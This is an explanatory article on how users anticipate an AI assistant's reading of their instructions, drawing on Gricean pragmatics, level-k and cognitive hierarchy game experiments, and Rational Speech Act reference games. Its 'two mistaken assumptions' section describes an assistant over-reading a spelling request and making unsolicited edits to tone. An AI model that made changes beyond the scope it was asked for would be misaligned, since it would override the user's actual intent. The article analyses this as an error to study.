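# How far users think about the way an AI will read their instructions, and what an assistant should assume

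## What does it mean to guess how an assistant will read you?

Two people can ask an AI assistant to "fix the spelling in this letter to my landlord" and want different things. One wants only the spelling corrected and expects the assistant to do just that. The other mentioned the landlord on purpose. The letter complains about a broken boiler while the lease is up for renewal, and this user expects the assistant to see that the tone needs some care too. Both have guessed how the assistant will read their words, probably without noticing, and either guess can be wrong.

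Linguists and philosophers study guesses of this kind in pragmatics, the study of how people work out what someone meant from the words they used. Economists study a similar question through games in which each player's best move depends on what the others will do. AI researchers have borrowed from both, since an assistant that returns one edited letter has to choose one reading of the request.

### Recovering an intention from words

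Much of pragmatics starts from the philosopher Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975). Grice proposed that conversation is to some degree a joint effort, in which each participant expects the others to contribute what the conversation's purpose requires at that point. He called this the cooperative principle. Under it he listed more specific maxims, by which speakers should give as much information as the purpose needs and no more, assert only what they believe and have evidence for, be relevant, and be clear.

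A hearer who assumes the speaker is cooperating can understand more than the words conventionally mean. In one of Grice's examples, a driver standing by his stopped car tells a passer-by that he is out of petrol, and the passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The answer would be irrelevant unless the passer-by thought the garage might be open and have petrol to sell, so the driver takes him to mean that too.

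Grice set out the hearer's reasoning as a series of steps, and they fit the letter fairly well. The user asked for help with the spelling and added that the letter goes to their landlord. Nothing suggests that they have stopped cooperating. The letter itself shows who will get it, so mentioning the landlord would be pointless unless the user thinks the recipient matters to the editing. The user knows that a reader can work this out and has done nothing to prevent it. So the user wants an edit that suits a landlord.

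The weak step is the claim that the addition would serve no purpose, since people also name the recipient simply to say which letter they mean. Grice noted that surplus information can mislead hearers into thinking it has a particular point. He also allowed that several explanations may fit what a speaker said, which makes the implied meaning indefinite. The user can settle the question by adding a few words, such as "the tone is deliberate". Grice considered it a feature of implied meanings that speakers can cancel them in this way.

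Grice stated his maxims as if the purpose of talk were to exchange information, but he admitted that this was too narrow, because people also talk to direct what others do. His comparison with practical help suits an assistant better. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects the helper to hand over four, rather than two or six. Similarly, changing the letter's tone would be more help than the first user wants, while correcting only the spelling would be too little for the second.

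### The ladder of readers and writers

Grice's hearer reasons about the speaker, and the speaker counts on the hearer to do so. In principle this never ends: the speaker has a model of the hearer, which contains a model of the speaker, and so on. As Schwarz (2023), in *Exploring the Rational Speech Act framework*, explains, theorists stop the regress by making each inner model simpler than the one around it, until they reach a hearer who takes in the literal content and does no reasoning about the speaker at all. Counting up from that hearer gives a ladder. Here is what each reader and writer on it does with the landlord letter:

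- The literal reader (level 0) takes the words at their conventional meaning, asks nothing about why the user chose them, and corrects the misspelled words.
- The level-1 writer expects a literal reader, and so types "fix the spelling" only if that is the whole job and adds "and make it more polite" if it is not.
- The level-2 reader assumes a level-1 writer and asks why the user chose these words over others, noticing both that they wrote "spelling" where they could have written "wording" and that they brought in the landlord.
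- The level-3 writer expects a level-2 reader, mentions the landlord, and leaves the point about tone for that reader to infer.
- The level-4 reader assumes a level-3 writer, treats the landlord as a deliberate instruction about tone, and may even take the user's silence about the wording as permission to rewrite it.

The first user above is a level-1 writer and the second is a level-3 writer. A person's depth of reasoning is the number of steps of "what will the other expect me to do" they use in a given situation, which may be fewer than they could use.

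Reasoning at a higher level is useful because a speaker who trusts the listener to make the right inferences can be more concise, as Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz (2024) point out in *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels*. They illustrate the level-2 step with a few coloured shapes, of which only a circle and a square are red. When a speaker asks for the red one, a literal listener cannot choose between them. A listener who considers the alternatives reasons that the speaker could have singled out the red square by saying "square", and so picks the circle.

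In the shapes example, the speaker has only a few words to choose from, so the listener can consider them all. The letter is harder because the user could have written "proofread", "tidy up", "check", "fix only the spelling" or many other things, and the reader has to decide which of these the user considered and rejected. The two clues in the request also conflict, because "spelling" suggests a narrow job and "landlord" may suggest a wider one. A level-2 reader can therefore reason correctly and still be unsure. The Rational Speech Act (RSA) model represents that uncertainty by replacing the ladder's firm conclusions with probabilities.

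### Numbers that do not carry over

Studies number these levels differently, so two papers can both report on "level-1 listeners" and mean people who reason in different ways. Naszádi and colleagues use the arrangement above, with listeners on the even levels and speakers on the odd ones. Franke and Degen (2016), in *Reasoning in Reference Games*, put a speaker and a listener on every level. They include a level-0 speaker who picks any true description at random and a level-1 listener who reasons about that speaker, neither of which appears in the arrangement above. Mayn and Demberg (2026), in *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game*, keep Franke and Degen's numbering, but point out that most of the literature uses "level 1" for the listener they call level 2.

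The word "literal" also varies in meaning. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) studies robots that learn what a person wants by watching them. Its "literal robot" infers the person's goal from their behaviour, assuming that the person is simply pursuing it. Because it infers a purpose, this robot is above level 0 on the ladder described earlier.

The numbers from economics transfer least well to instructions written for an assistant. Franke and Degen's hierarchy adapts the level-k model, which behavioural economists use to describe play in games, to language. In that model, a level-0 player follows some simple rule, and each higher level makes the best reply to the level just below. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012) explain in their survey, *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, that the level-0 rule is usually a random choice among the available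 moves. Theorists start from literal meaning only in games where players send messages, with senders who tell the truth and receivers who believe them. A level-2 player in a number-guessing contest is thus predicting someone who is replying to random play, and nothing in that contest corresponds to the ordinary meaning of a sentence. The players are also trying to outguess each other, whereas the user and the assistant are both supposed to want a good letter.

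### Two mistaken assumptions

A user can go wrong by expecting an assistant to infer too little or too much. The assistant over-reads when it acts on a meaning the user did not intend to convey, and under-reads when it misses a meaning the user left for it to infer.

| The user assumes that the assistant | In fact the assistant | What happens to the letter | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| reads literally | infers more | The user wanted correct spelling only. The assistant also softens a demand for repairs that was meant to sound hard. | Over-reading |
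| infers more | reads literally | The user wanted a gentler tone as well. The spelling is now perfect and the insult in the second paragraph is still there. | Under-reading |

In both rows, the user's wording made sense for the assistant they had in mind. The first user didn't write "leave the tone alone" because they expected a literal reader that would never change the tone, while the second didn't mention tone because they expected an attentive reader to think of it anyway.

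The same two errors can occur without words. Milli and Dragan describe a person showing a robot a route past a lawn. Someone who is simply walking, and knows the grass is allowed, may take either the grass or the pavement. Someone who wants to teach the robot that the grass is allowed will deliberately step on it. Suppose the robot sees a person keep to the pavement. If it wrongly assumes the person is teaching, it concludes too firmly that the grass is forbidden. If it wrongly assumes the person is simply walking, it doesn't conclude this firmly enough.

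Lists of what goes wrong in conversations with assistants only partly separate the two errors. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) has a category for unsolicited action, which covers edits and additions outside the user's scope, and over-reading belongs there. Under-reading has no category of its own and could count as misinterpretation or as a mismatch with the user's expectations. It is also easy to overlook, because the result may be what *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) calls "technically correct".

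The two mistakes also need a different correction from a misunderstood word. If an assistant took "spelling" to include grammar, the user can explain the word. But explaining it again will achieve little if the assistant took the mention of the landlord as a hint, because the error is in what it assumed about the user. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), a study of how language models follow instructions, makes this distinction between repairing literal content and repairing an inference from context.

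Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* that users both overestimate and underestimate assistants. They write that because assistants sound fluent, users often assume the system can work out missing goals or resolve ambiguity by itself, which is the assumption in the second row of the table. Other users underestimate what an assistant can do and fall back on generic commands. This matches the first row only loosely, since a person may type a generic command out of habit and still hope the assistant will infer a lot.

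Jo and colleagues are more interested in a user who fits neither row because they have not yet decided what they want. Someone may ask for help with the letter before deciding whether to threaten the landlord or stay on good terms. The assistant then has no intended reading to get right or wrong, and a finished letter may settle the matter before the user has thought about it. This matters more for an essay or a life decision than for a spelling check, but it shows a limit of the ladder, which depends on the writer having something definite to convey.

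### Depth, starting belief and missing knowledge

A request can misfire because the user thought too many steps ahead, not only because they thought too few. In the second row of the table, the user reasons further than a level-1 writer would, and the request fails because a literal reader would have done well with the plainer wording. The writer's depth needs to suit the reader. Crawford and colleagues suspect that people in games stop after a few steps mainly because they expect others to go no further, though they call the evidence inconclusive. If that is right, how far a person reasons depends partly on how far they expect the other side to reason.

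Users can also reason the same number of steps from different starting beliefs. Suppose two users each reason one step. One believes that an assistant behaves like a spell-checker by default, and types "fix the spelling". The other believes that it will improve any text it gets, whatever the request, and types "fix the spelling and change nothing else". Their requests differ because they disagree about what the assistant does by default. In *Out of your mind*, Burchardi and Penczynski (2014) study this starting belief in its own right, using players' written accounts of their reasoning.

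Reasoning further about how the assistant will read an instruction does not correct a false starting belief, and can entrench it. Suppose the assistant tends to improve whatever text it gets, but a user thinks it works like a spell-checker. The user may reason that the assistant knows people write to it as they would to a spell-checker, and so will take "spelling" strictly. This makes the user more confident in the same mistake. Experience with the assistant would help, as would a sentence from the assistant saying what it changed.

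A user can also be wrong about which facts the assistant has. On Grice's account, a hearer can work out an implied meaning only if the relevant background is available to both sides and both assume that it is. Theorists call this background common ground, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) distinguishes it from information that two people both happen to have. If Betty emails Fred and Barney separately that she will be in town, both men know, but neither can rely on the other knowing unless she writes to them jointly. Speakers rely on what they believe is common ground, and they can be mistaken. The user with the boiler has been thinking about the lease renewal for weeks, but the assistant has only one letter, which may not mention the renewal.

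One more step of reasoning sometimes reveals a gap like this. *Understanding verbal understanding* (Sperber, 1994) gives an example from the hearer's side. At a party, Carol tells John that it is late. John has been worrying about a delivery, so he first takes her to mean that the delivery is late. If he were a naive hearer, he would stop there. A more cautious John asks whether Carol could have expected him to think of the delivery. He remembers that she knows nothing about it and moves on to the next possible meaning, that the baby-sitter is waiting and they should go home.

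The extra step works because John already knows what Carol is unaware of. In the same way, a user who considers what the assistant can see will add a line about the lease. But a user who wrongly believes they uploaded the lease will write the same request no matter how many steps they take. Much the same is true of errors about the task itself. *BASIS* (2026), a test of how well AI agents handle users' false beliefs, calls these errors belief-reality mismatches. If a user attaches last month's draft by accident, thinking about how the assistant will read the request won't produce the right file, but a question from the assistant might.

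## How many steps ahead do people reason in strategic games?

Economists measure how many steps ahead people reason by paying them to play games in which each extra step leads to a different move. Most players whose reasoning can be identified take between one and three steps. A player who stops after two steps may be unable to go further or may expect the others to stop sooner, and the number of steps alone doesn't show which.

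### Two models of limited reasoning

In the level-k model, a level-0 player usually chooses at random. Each player above level 0 believes that everyone else is exactly one level lower and plays the best reply to them.

Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, changed that assumption. In their model, a player who takes k steps believes that the others are a mixture of everyone below, from step 0 up to step k − 1. The player judges the proportions within that mixture correctly, but overlooks the possibility that anyone else thinks as far or further. Camerer and colleagues assumed that the number of steps in the population follows a Poisson distribution, so that the share of players who take k steps is

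f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

where τ is the average number of steps. If τ is 1.5, about 22 percent of players take no steps, 33 percent take one, 25 percent take two and the rest take more. A two-step player then believes that 40 percent of the others choose at random and 60 percent take one step.

The two models give different answers in the guessing game. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Random choices average 50, so a level-1 player picks 33, which is two-thirds of 50. A level-2 player expects everyone to pick 33 and picks 22. A two-step player in the cognitive hierarchy expects a mixture of random choices and 33s with an average of 40, and so picks 27. Here is how the choices continue, leaving aside the small effect of a player's own number on the average:

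| Steps | Level-k | Cognitive hierarchy (τ = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | random, averaging 50 | random, averaging 50 |
| 1 | 33 | 33 |
| 2 | 22 | 27 |
| 3 | 15 | 24 |
| 4 | 10 | 23 |

In the cognitive hierarchy model, extra steps of reasoning soon make little difference to a player's choice, because each step adds only a small group to the mixture of opponents the player expects. But level-k choices keep falling towards 0, the game's equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing only their own number. A player can also reach 0 by elimination. Two-thirds of the average can never exceed 67, so picking anything higher makes no sense. If everyone sees that, nothing above 44 makes sense either, and repeating the argument eventually rules out every number above 0.

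### What people choose in the guessing game

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, had groups of 15 to 18 students play four rounds, with a prize of about $13 a round. In the two-thirds version, the first guesses of 67 students averaged about 37, and nobody chose 0. Almost half of the guesses were close to the one-step or two-step number, and at most a tenth reflected more steps. When Nagel changed the target to half the average, the guesses fell and clustered near the new one-step and two-step numbers, 25 and 12.5. This is good evidence that many students were reasoning from an assumed average of 50, because guesses based on a liking for particular numbers would not have moved with the target.

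Agranov, Potamites and colleagues (2012) report in *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels* that Nagel's intervals for levels 0 to 3 contain only about 60 percent of the guesses in her two-thirds-of-the-average game. The rest fall between or beyond the intervals, and the level-k model does not specifically explain them.

The guesses fell towards zero over the four rounds, but most students did not reason more steps ahead. They started from a lower number each time. When Nagel measured each guess from the previous round's average instead of from 50, two steps remained the most common depth. Two steps was also about right in the first round of the two-thirds sessions, where the best guess would have been around 25 and a student who reasoned all the way to 0 would have lost.

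Groups of players differ quite a lot in how many steps ahead they reason. Camerer and colleagues fitted their model to 24 sets of guessing-game data and estimated an average of 1.0 steps for a group of chief executives, 1.1 for a group of 80-year-olds, 3.0 for one group of Caltech students and 3.7 for game theorists. The estimate roughly doubled when the prize rose from $1 to $4, although only 14 people played for the higher prize. Camerer and colleagues also found that averages between 1 and 2 fitted well across nearly 100 games of several kinds, and they suggested 1.5 as a default for predicting new games.

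However, a single guess is weak evidence about how someone thought. One player may pick 22 as the best reply to others guessing 33. Another may rule out everything above 67, assume the remaining numbers are equally likely, and take two-thirds of their average, about 33, which also gives 22.

Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006), in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, separated such rules by having 88 people play 16 different games without feedback. Each player had their own range of allowed guesses and aimed for a given multiple of their partner's guess. In one game, a player with a range of 100 to 900 aims for half of the partner's guess, while the partner, with a range of 300 to 500, aims for 0.7 of the player's. A level-1 player expects the partner to guess 400 on average, and so guesses 200. A level-2 player expects a level-1 partner to guess 350, and so guesses 175.

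Over 16 games, these rules produce sequences of guesses that people are unlikely to match by accident. Of the 88 people, 43 matched one rule's guesses exactly in at least seven games: 20 followed level 1, 12 followed level 2, three followed level 3 and eight played the equilibrium. Costa-Gomes and Crawford left 33 of the 88 unclassified, even after a statistical analysis that also used records of which information people had looked up. Level-k reasoning therefore describes a large minority very precisely but explains little of what many of the others did.

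### The 11–20 game

Arad and Rubinstein (2012), in *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, designed a game in which a single choice shows a player's level of reasoning more plainly. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other receives an extra 20 shekels.

Asking for 20 is the obvious starting point, since it brings the most money to someone who ignores the other player. A player who expects 20 asks for 19, one who expects 19 asks for 18, and one who expects 18 asks for 17. The arithmetic is easy, and the player doesn't need to be certain, since 18 is still the best request for someone who thinks slightly more than half of the others will ask for 19. Players also can't find a stable pair of requests by some other route, because at least one of the two would always want to change. In equilibrium,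 players would choose at random with particular probabilities, and half of all requests would be for 15 or 16.

Arad and Rubinstein gave the game to 108 economics undergraduates at Tel Aviv University who had not studied game theory. Other students played the two variants in the last columns. The figures are percentages of players, with some rounding:

| Request | Steps from 20 | Equilibrium of basic game | Basic game | Cycle version | Costless version |
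|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 13 | 15 |
| 19 | 1 | 10 | 12 | 47 | 40 |
| 18 | 2 | 15 | 30 | 22 | 21 |
| 17 | 3 | 20 | 32 | 10 | 9 |
| 11 to 16 | 4 or more | 50 | 20 | 7 | 16 |

In the basic game, 74 percent of students asked for 17, 18 or 19. After everyone had chosen, Arad and Rubinstein asked them, without warning, to explain their choices in writing. Almost all of those who asked for 17 to 19 described reasoning step by step from 20, although the share was lower, at 77 percent, among those who chose 17. Many of those who asked for 16 or lower said they had guessed, and only one student described 16 as the result of four steps. The 20 percent in the bottom row is therefore much higher than the share who reasoned that far.

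The two variants tested possible reasons for stopping early. Students may have stopped because 20 was not a prominent enough starting point. The cycle version, which 72 students played, made 20 more attractive by also giving the bonus to a player who asked for 20 when the other asked for 11. Students may also have stopped because each step down meant giving up another certain shekel. The costless version, which 53 students played, guaranteed the same 17 shekels for every choice below 20.

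In both versions, 19 became the most common choice, so most students took fewer steps of reasoning than before. Arad and Rubinstein suggest that students saw that 20 had become more attractive, expected more people to choose it, and so chose 19.

Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2017) found a similar spread in a labour-market revelation game, where workers decide whether to pay to reveal how productive they are. Judging by these decisions, levels 2 and 3 were the most common, with roughly 30 percent of players at level 0 or 1 and 25 percent at level 4 or above. The 25 percent suggests that deep reasoning is not so rare, but it is inferred from choices, and players' explanations in the 11–20 game show that people can make a high-level choice without reasoning that deeply.

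### Ability or belief about others?

Agranov and colleagues tested how beliefs about opponents affect guesses by giving undergraduates the two-thirds game and changing only their opponents. The average guess was 35 against fellow undergraduates and 29 against seven economics graduate students with training in such games. A tenth of the players chose numbers below 1 against the graduate students, which nobody had done against fellow undergraduates.

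Another group played against seven computers that picked numbers at random. Here the level-1 choice is the best one however far a player is able to reason, and 49 percent made it, compared with 25 percent of those who faced fellow undergraduates. Anyone who judged depth from these guesses alone would have put all of them at level 1. (A language model, unlike these computers, might itself reason about the player.)

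In a further test, 54 students each guessed a number for every mixture of computers and graduate students, from seven computers to none. The average guess fell as graduate students replaced computers, but slightly more than half of the 54 seemed to choose haphazardly throughout.

Costa-Gomes and Crawford taught a separate set of people to follow one particular rule, such as level 2 or equilibrium, and paid them according to how well they did against a computer whose rule they knew. A large majority could work out the right guesses, whichever rule they had learned. This again suggests that the untrained players departed from equilibrium in good part because of what they expected their partners to do. But the training may have given people an idea they would not have had on their own.

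Beliefs about other players cannot fully explain how people play the two-thirds game. In a two-person version, two-thirds of the average is always nearer to the lower number, so 0 can never lose. Grosskopf and Nagel (2007), in *Rational Reasoning or Adaptive Behavior?*, used this version to separate players' doubts about other people's rationality from limits on their own. According to Agranov and colleagues' description of the experiment, most people chose numbers above 0 in the early rounds. No belief about the other player makes that a better choice, so these people had missed something about the game.

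Alaoui and Penta (2014), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, model depth of reasoning as depending on both a person's ability and their beliefs about the opponent. They treat people as if they weigh the value of each further step against the mental effort it takes, and stop when the effort outweighs the value. This sets the maximum number of steps a person can use. Someone who expects the opponent to stop early will use fewer, so a person who understands five steps may take only three against an opponent they expect to take two.

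They tested the model with a version of the 11–20 game that also pays a small bonus for a tie. When they raised the reward for undercutting from 20 to 80 tokens, students asked for lower numbers, which means they were reasoning more steps ahead. Students also reasoned further ahead against opponents they had reason to think were stronger, such as mathematics and science students or people with high scores on a logic-based test.

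Higher stakes can make a player think harder or make the player expect the opponent to think harder. Alaoui and Penta (2017), in *Reasoning about Others' Reasoning*, used a tutorial to test whether players had reached the limit of their own reasoning. Eighty students played the game, learned how the chain of best replies leads down to 11, and then played again against people who had not had the tutorial. A student who had stopped at 17 only because they expected an opponent to choose 18 would have no reason to change.

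Many people did change their requests. Against opponents from their own group, requests fell by 0.7 to 0.9 on average, or a little less than one step. Humanities students and low scorers lowered their requests by almost two steps when they faced the supposedly stronger group. Mathematics and science students and high scorers did not change their requests significantly against the supposedly weaker group. This is what we would expect if people reach their own limits mainly against opponents they consider clever. Part of the change may have come from hearing a lesson that ended at 11, but that alone would not explain why the effect depended so much on the opponent.

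People can also follow more layers of thought than they usually act on. Arad and Rubinstein cite the literary scholar Lisa Zunshine, who puts the comfortable limit for readers at about five nested states of mind, as in "Ann knows that Ben thinks that Carl wants Ben to believe that Dora was angry." They also cite experiments by the psychologists Kinderman, Dunbar and Bentall, in which most people lost track when two characters took turns thinking about each other's thoughts four times, though almost everyone could follow fewer turns.

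Arad and Rubinstein suspect that this limit helps explain why four-step play is so rare, but difficulty with nested sentences cannot fully explain why players stop at 17. The game is easier than a nested sentence because a player can work out that 20 leads to 19, 19 to 18 and 18 to 17 while remembering only the latest number, whereas a reader has to keep every thinker in mind.

### Does a level belong to the person or the game?

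If depth were a stable trait, an experimenter could measure it in one game and use it to predict play in another. Within one family of games, the evidence is fairly encouraging. The 43 people whose rules Costa-Gomes and Crawford could identify from their guesses kept returning to the same rule as the numbers changed. Choo and Kaplan (2014), in *Are Behaviours in the "11-20" Game Well Explained by the level-k Model?*, altered the 11–20 game in ways that changed the level-k predictions but not the equilibrium. Once they allowed for some error in players' replies, they found consistent shares of each level across the versions, and the level-k models explained the choices better than the equilibrium-based alternatives. This result is about the population as a whole, though, so individuals could have switched levels while the shares stayed the same.

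A person's measured level may also be a poor predictor of how they respond to a new opponent. In an experiment by Georganas, Healy and Weber, which Agranov and colleagues describe, people played against a random opponent, the best scorer on a strategy quiz and the worst scorer. Some adjusted their play against stronger opponents, but neither their quiz scores nor their levels predicted who would.

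Goeree, Louis and Zhang (2016), in *Noisy Introspection in the “11–20” Game*, raised a more serious difficulty. They put the ten amounts in a row of boxes, and a player won the bonus by choosing the box immediately to the left of the other player's. When the amounts rise from left to right, this is the ordinary 11–20 game. The 72 students who played that version behaved much as the Tel Aviv students had, with 77 percent at levels 1 to 3.

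Then Goeree and colleagues reordered the boxes so that the amounts ran down from 19 to 11, with 20 still at the far right. By the same level-k logic, a level-1 player should still choose the box next to 20, which now holds only 11, and a level-9 player should choose 19. Many students still chose 19, but it seems very unlikely that they were reasoning nine steps ahead.

Players had a simpler reason to choose 19, which is that it gives up only one point compared with 20 and wins 20 more if the other player happens to pick the neighbouring box. This makes sense if they expect other people to be a little unpredictable. In the noisy introspection model, players at each level tend to choose options with higher expected payoffs but sometimes choose others, and they expect the same of the level below. The probability of an option is proportional to e^(payoff/μ), where μ measures the noise. If μ is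 zero, players always make the best reply and the model becomes ordinary level-k. Goeree and colleagues estimated the model from the basic game and found that it predicted choices in the reordered games very well.

The students' stated beliefs support this account. When Goeree and colleagues asked how many of the others would choose each box, nobody in the 11–20 games predicted that everyone would choose the same one, and 87 percent of the answers divided people among three to seven boxes. *Testing Cognitive Hierarchy Assumptions*, by Fragiadakis, Kovaliukaite and Rojo Arjona (2017), also reports that people often expected a few naive players alongside others who respond to them. Both findings count against the level-k assumption that players see everyone else as exactly one level below them.

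Even allowing for noise, there is still evidence of a limit of about three steps in the basic game. Given what the Tel Aviv students chose, a request for 16 would have earned 22.4 shekels on average, more than the 20.4 for 18 or the 20.2 for 19, yet only 6 percent asked for 16. The written explanations are even harder to attribute to noise, because the students described their own steps of reasoning.

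Inferring how deeply people reasoned takes more caution when they haven't explained their choices. Lindner and Sutter (2013), in *Level-k reasoning and time pressure in the 11-20 money request game*, found that limited depth persisted when people played repeatedly, but that time pressure moved their choices closer to equilibrium. They say this may be a coincidence, and the hurried players had probably not reasoned more deeply. It is safer to treat a level as describing how someone played a particular game against particular opponents than as a fixed trait.

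### Why games are an imperfect guide to communication

Arad and Rubinstein point out that undercutting in the 11–20 game takes nothing from the other player. But a player gets the bonus only by ending up exactly one step ahead of the other, so the two players cannot both get it. A user and an assistant succeed together, so the user has no reason to stay a step ahead of the assistant.

In a cooperative task, extra steps of reasoning may not change what people do. Camerer and colleagues show this with the stag hunt, in which two players each choose between a safe option and a risky one. The risky option pays 1 if both choose it and nothing otherwise, while the safe option always pays a smaller amount. A one-step player expects the partner to choose at random, and so takes the risk if the safe amount is below one half. Players who reason two or more steps make the same choice.

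Alaoui and Penta give the general reason in their 2014 paper. If a player starts from an equilibrium, best replies lead back to the same action. Suppose a user and an assistant both start from the idea that "fix the spelling" means correcting the spelling and nothing else. A user who asks what the assistant will expect, and what it will think the user expects, types the same words as a user who never considered the matter, so nobody could tell from the request how many steps either had taken. To measure depth of reasoning in conversation, an experimenter needs words that a literal reader would interpret differently from someone who thinks further about what the user meant.

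## How many steps do speakers and listeners reason about each other?

Psychologists use reference games to measure how deeply people reason about each other in conversation. In these games, a speaker uses one word or picture to get a listener to pick the right object from a small set. Most speakers take one step of reasoning. Listeners vary much more, and many guess among the objects that fit the word or picture.

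### The Rational Speech Act model

The RSA model turns the ladder of readers and writers into probabilities. Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, give its general form. With the levels numbered as on the ladder, it comes to three equations:

R₀(o | w) ∝ t(w, o) × P(o)

Wₙ(w | o) ∝ exp(α × [ln Rₙ₋₁(o | w) − C(w)])

Rₙ(o | w) ∝ Wₙ₋₁(w | o) × P(o)

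Here is what the symbols mean:

- R(o | w) is the probability that a reader who gets the word w picks the object o.
- W(w | o) is the probability that a writer who means the object o picks the word w.
- The small number n is the level, which is even for readers and odd for writers.
- t(w, o) is 1 if the word is true of the object and 0 if it is not.
- P(o) is the prior, meaning how likely the reader thinks each object is before getting any word.
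- C(w) is the cost of a word, such as the effort of typing a long one.
- α is the writer's rationality. At 0 the writer picks any true word at random, and as α grows the writer settles on the best word more and more reliably.
- ∝ means "in proportion to". To get probabilities, work out the right-hand side for every option and divide each result by the total.

A word's usefulness is the logarithm, ln, of the chance that it would lead the reader one level down to the right object. If α is 1 and every word's cost is 0, exp and ln cancel out, so the writer uses each word in proportion to that chance.

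Suppose there are three objects, a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the writer can say "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". All three objects are equally likely, α is 1 and no word takes effort to write. A level-0 reader who gets "blue" or "square" gives each of the two matching objects a probability of 0.50. "Circle" and "green" each match only one object, so the reader gives that object a probability of 1.

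The level-1 writer uses those figures to choose a word. For the blue circle, "circle" would always work and "blue" would work half the time, so the writer uses "circle" with probability 1/1.5, or 0.67, and "blue" with probability 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. For the blue square, "blue" and "square" would each work half the time, so the writer uses them equally often.

| The writer means | Level-1 writer | Level-3 writer |
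|---|---|---|
| Blue square | "blue" 0.50, "square" 0.50 | "blue" 0.50, "square" 0.50 |
| Blue circle | "blue" 0.33, "circle" 0.67 | "blue" 0.29, "circle" 0.71 |
| Green square | "green" 0.67, "square" 0.33 | "green" 0.71, "square" 0.29 |

A level-2 reader who sees "blue" asks which object a level-1 writer would more often describe with that word. This reader gives the blue square a probability of 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.33) = 0.60. The level-3 writer expects this reader, and so uses "blue" for the circle a little less often (0.29 instead of 0.33). The level-4 reader therefore gives the blue square a higher probability, 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.29), or about 0.64.

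Each further step adds less. Going from level 0 to level 2 adds 0.10 to the probability of the blue square, level 4 adds about 0.04 more, and level 6 adds less than 0.02. However many steps the reader takes, the probability never rises above two-thirds. Raising the writer's rationality from 1 to 2 has a larger effect, bringing the level-2 reader's probability to 0.71. A strong preference for the blue square is therefore weak evidence of deep reasoning, since the reader may just expect writers to choose their words carefully.

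The prior can also reverse the answer. If the reader starts out thinking the blue circle is twice as likely as the blue square, perhaps because the circle stands out, the level-2 probability of the blue square falls to 0.43. The reader then picks the circle, even after reasoning correctly about the writer.

### Individuals behind the average

Franke and Degen ran a game like this online with 60 listeners and 60 speakers. They analysed the results of 51 listeners and 50 speakers, leaving out those who made the most errors. The objects were monsters and robots wearing hats or scarves. Speakers had only four messages, for green monsters, purple monsters, red hats and blue hats. Each person completed 66 trials, including 12 in a simple condition and 12 in a complex one.

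In the simple condition, a listener might receive the message "red hat" and see a robot and a green monster, both wearing red hats. The speaker could have sent "green monster" for the monster but had no other message for the robot, so the robot is the better choice.

In the complex condition, a listener might get the message "green monster" and see a green monster in a red hat, a green monster in a blue hat, and a robot in a red hat. The speaker could instead have sent "blue hat", which fits only one monster, or "red hat", which fits both the other monster and the robot. A listener who expects the speaker to prefer the clearer message therefore picks the monster in the red hat, because a speaker who meant the other monster would have said "blue hat".

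Listeners chose the right object 77 percent of the time in the simple condition and 57 percent in the complex one. When two objects were identical and listeners could only guess, they were right 46 percent of the time.

A level-2 listener should solve both conditions and a literal listener neither. Franke and Degen also allowed for a listener who assumes that the speaker picks a true message at random. Such a speaker would always send "red hat" for the robot but only half the time for the monster, so this listener solves the simple condition and has to guess in the complex one. Franke and Degen estimated from each person's choices that about 30 percent of listeners were literal, 56 percent were of this intermediate kind and 14 percent were at level 2. Speakers were more alike, with about 84 percent at level 1, 12 percent choosing among true messages at random and 4 percent reasoning further.

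An average can hide differences like these. If 14 percent of listeners always solved the complex condition and everyone else guessed, the average would be 57 percent, which is what Franke and Degen observed. The average could also be 57 percent if every listener slightly favoured the right answer. An RSA model with only level-1 speakers and level-2 listeners matched the averages with a correlation of 0.997, although few of the listeners behaved like level-2 listeners.

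Franke and Degen compared models that predicted each person's choices. For listeners, a model that allowed any mixture of types did more than 30 billion times better than one that put 95 percent of them at level 2. For speakers, a model that put 95 percent at level 1 did about four times better than one that allowed any mixture.

Mayn and Demberg repeated the listener's task with 254 people. They used coloured shapes because they had found earlier that people sometimes got the monster problems right by relying on superficial resemblance. Their listeners chose correctly in 72 percent of simple trials and 62 percent of complex ones. When grouped by performance, 34 percent of the listeners looked literal, 26 percent intermediate and 40 percent level 2. Franke and Degen may have found so few at level 2 because their sample was smaller and their pictures were different.

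Mayn and Demberg also asked people to explain their choices on one simple and one complex trial. Nobody described a speaker who picked messages at random. Even people who succeeded only in the simple case said that the speaker would have sent a different message for the other object. In another experiment, Mayn and Demberg told listeners that the messages came from a simple, literal program, and the listeners stopped drawing the inference. The intermediate group therefore probably includes many people who can reason as level-2 readers when the problem is easy enough.

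### A literal listener that does as well as RSA

Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, doubted that most listeners in these games think about the speaker at all. They reexamined the 2012 experiment with which Frank and Goodman introduced the RSA model. The model's predictions had correlated at 0.99 with listeners' choices, but only about a quarter of the trials gave listeners anything to gain from reasoning about the speaker. In the others, either the word fitted only one object or reasoning could not determine which object the speaker meant.

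Sikos and colleagues therefore compared RSA with a simpler model. In the simpler model, a literal listener rules out the objects that don't fit the word and chooses among the rest by salience, which is how likely a speaker is to refer to each object regardless of the word used. To measure salience, the researchers told a separate group of participants that the speaker had said something incomprehensible and asked which object he probably meant.

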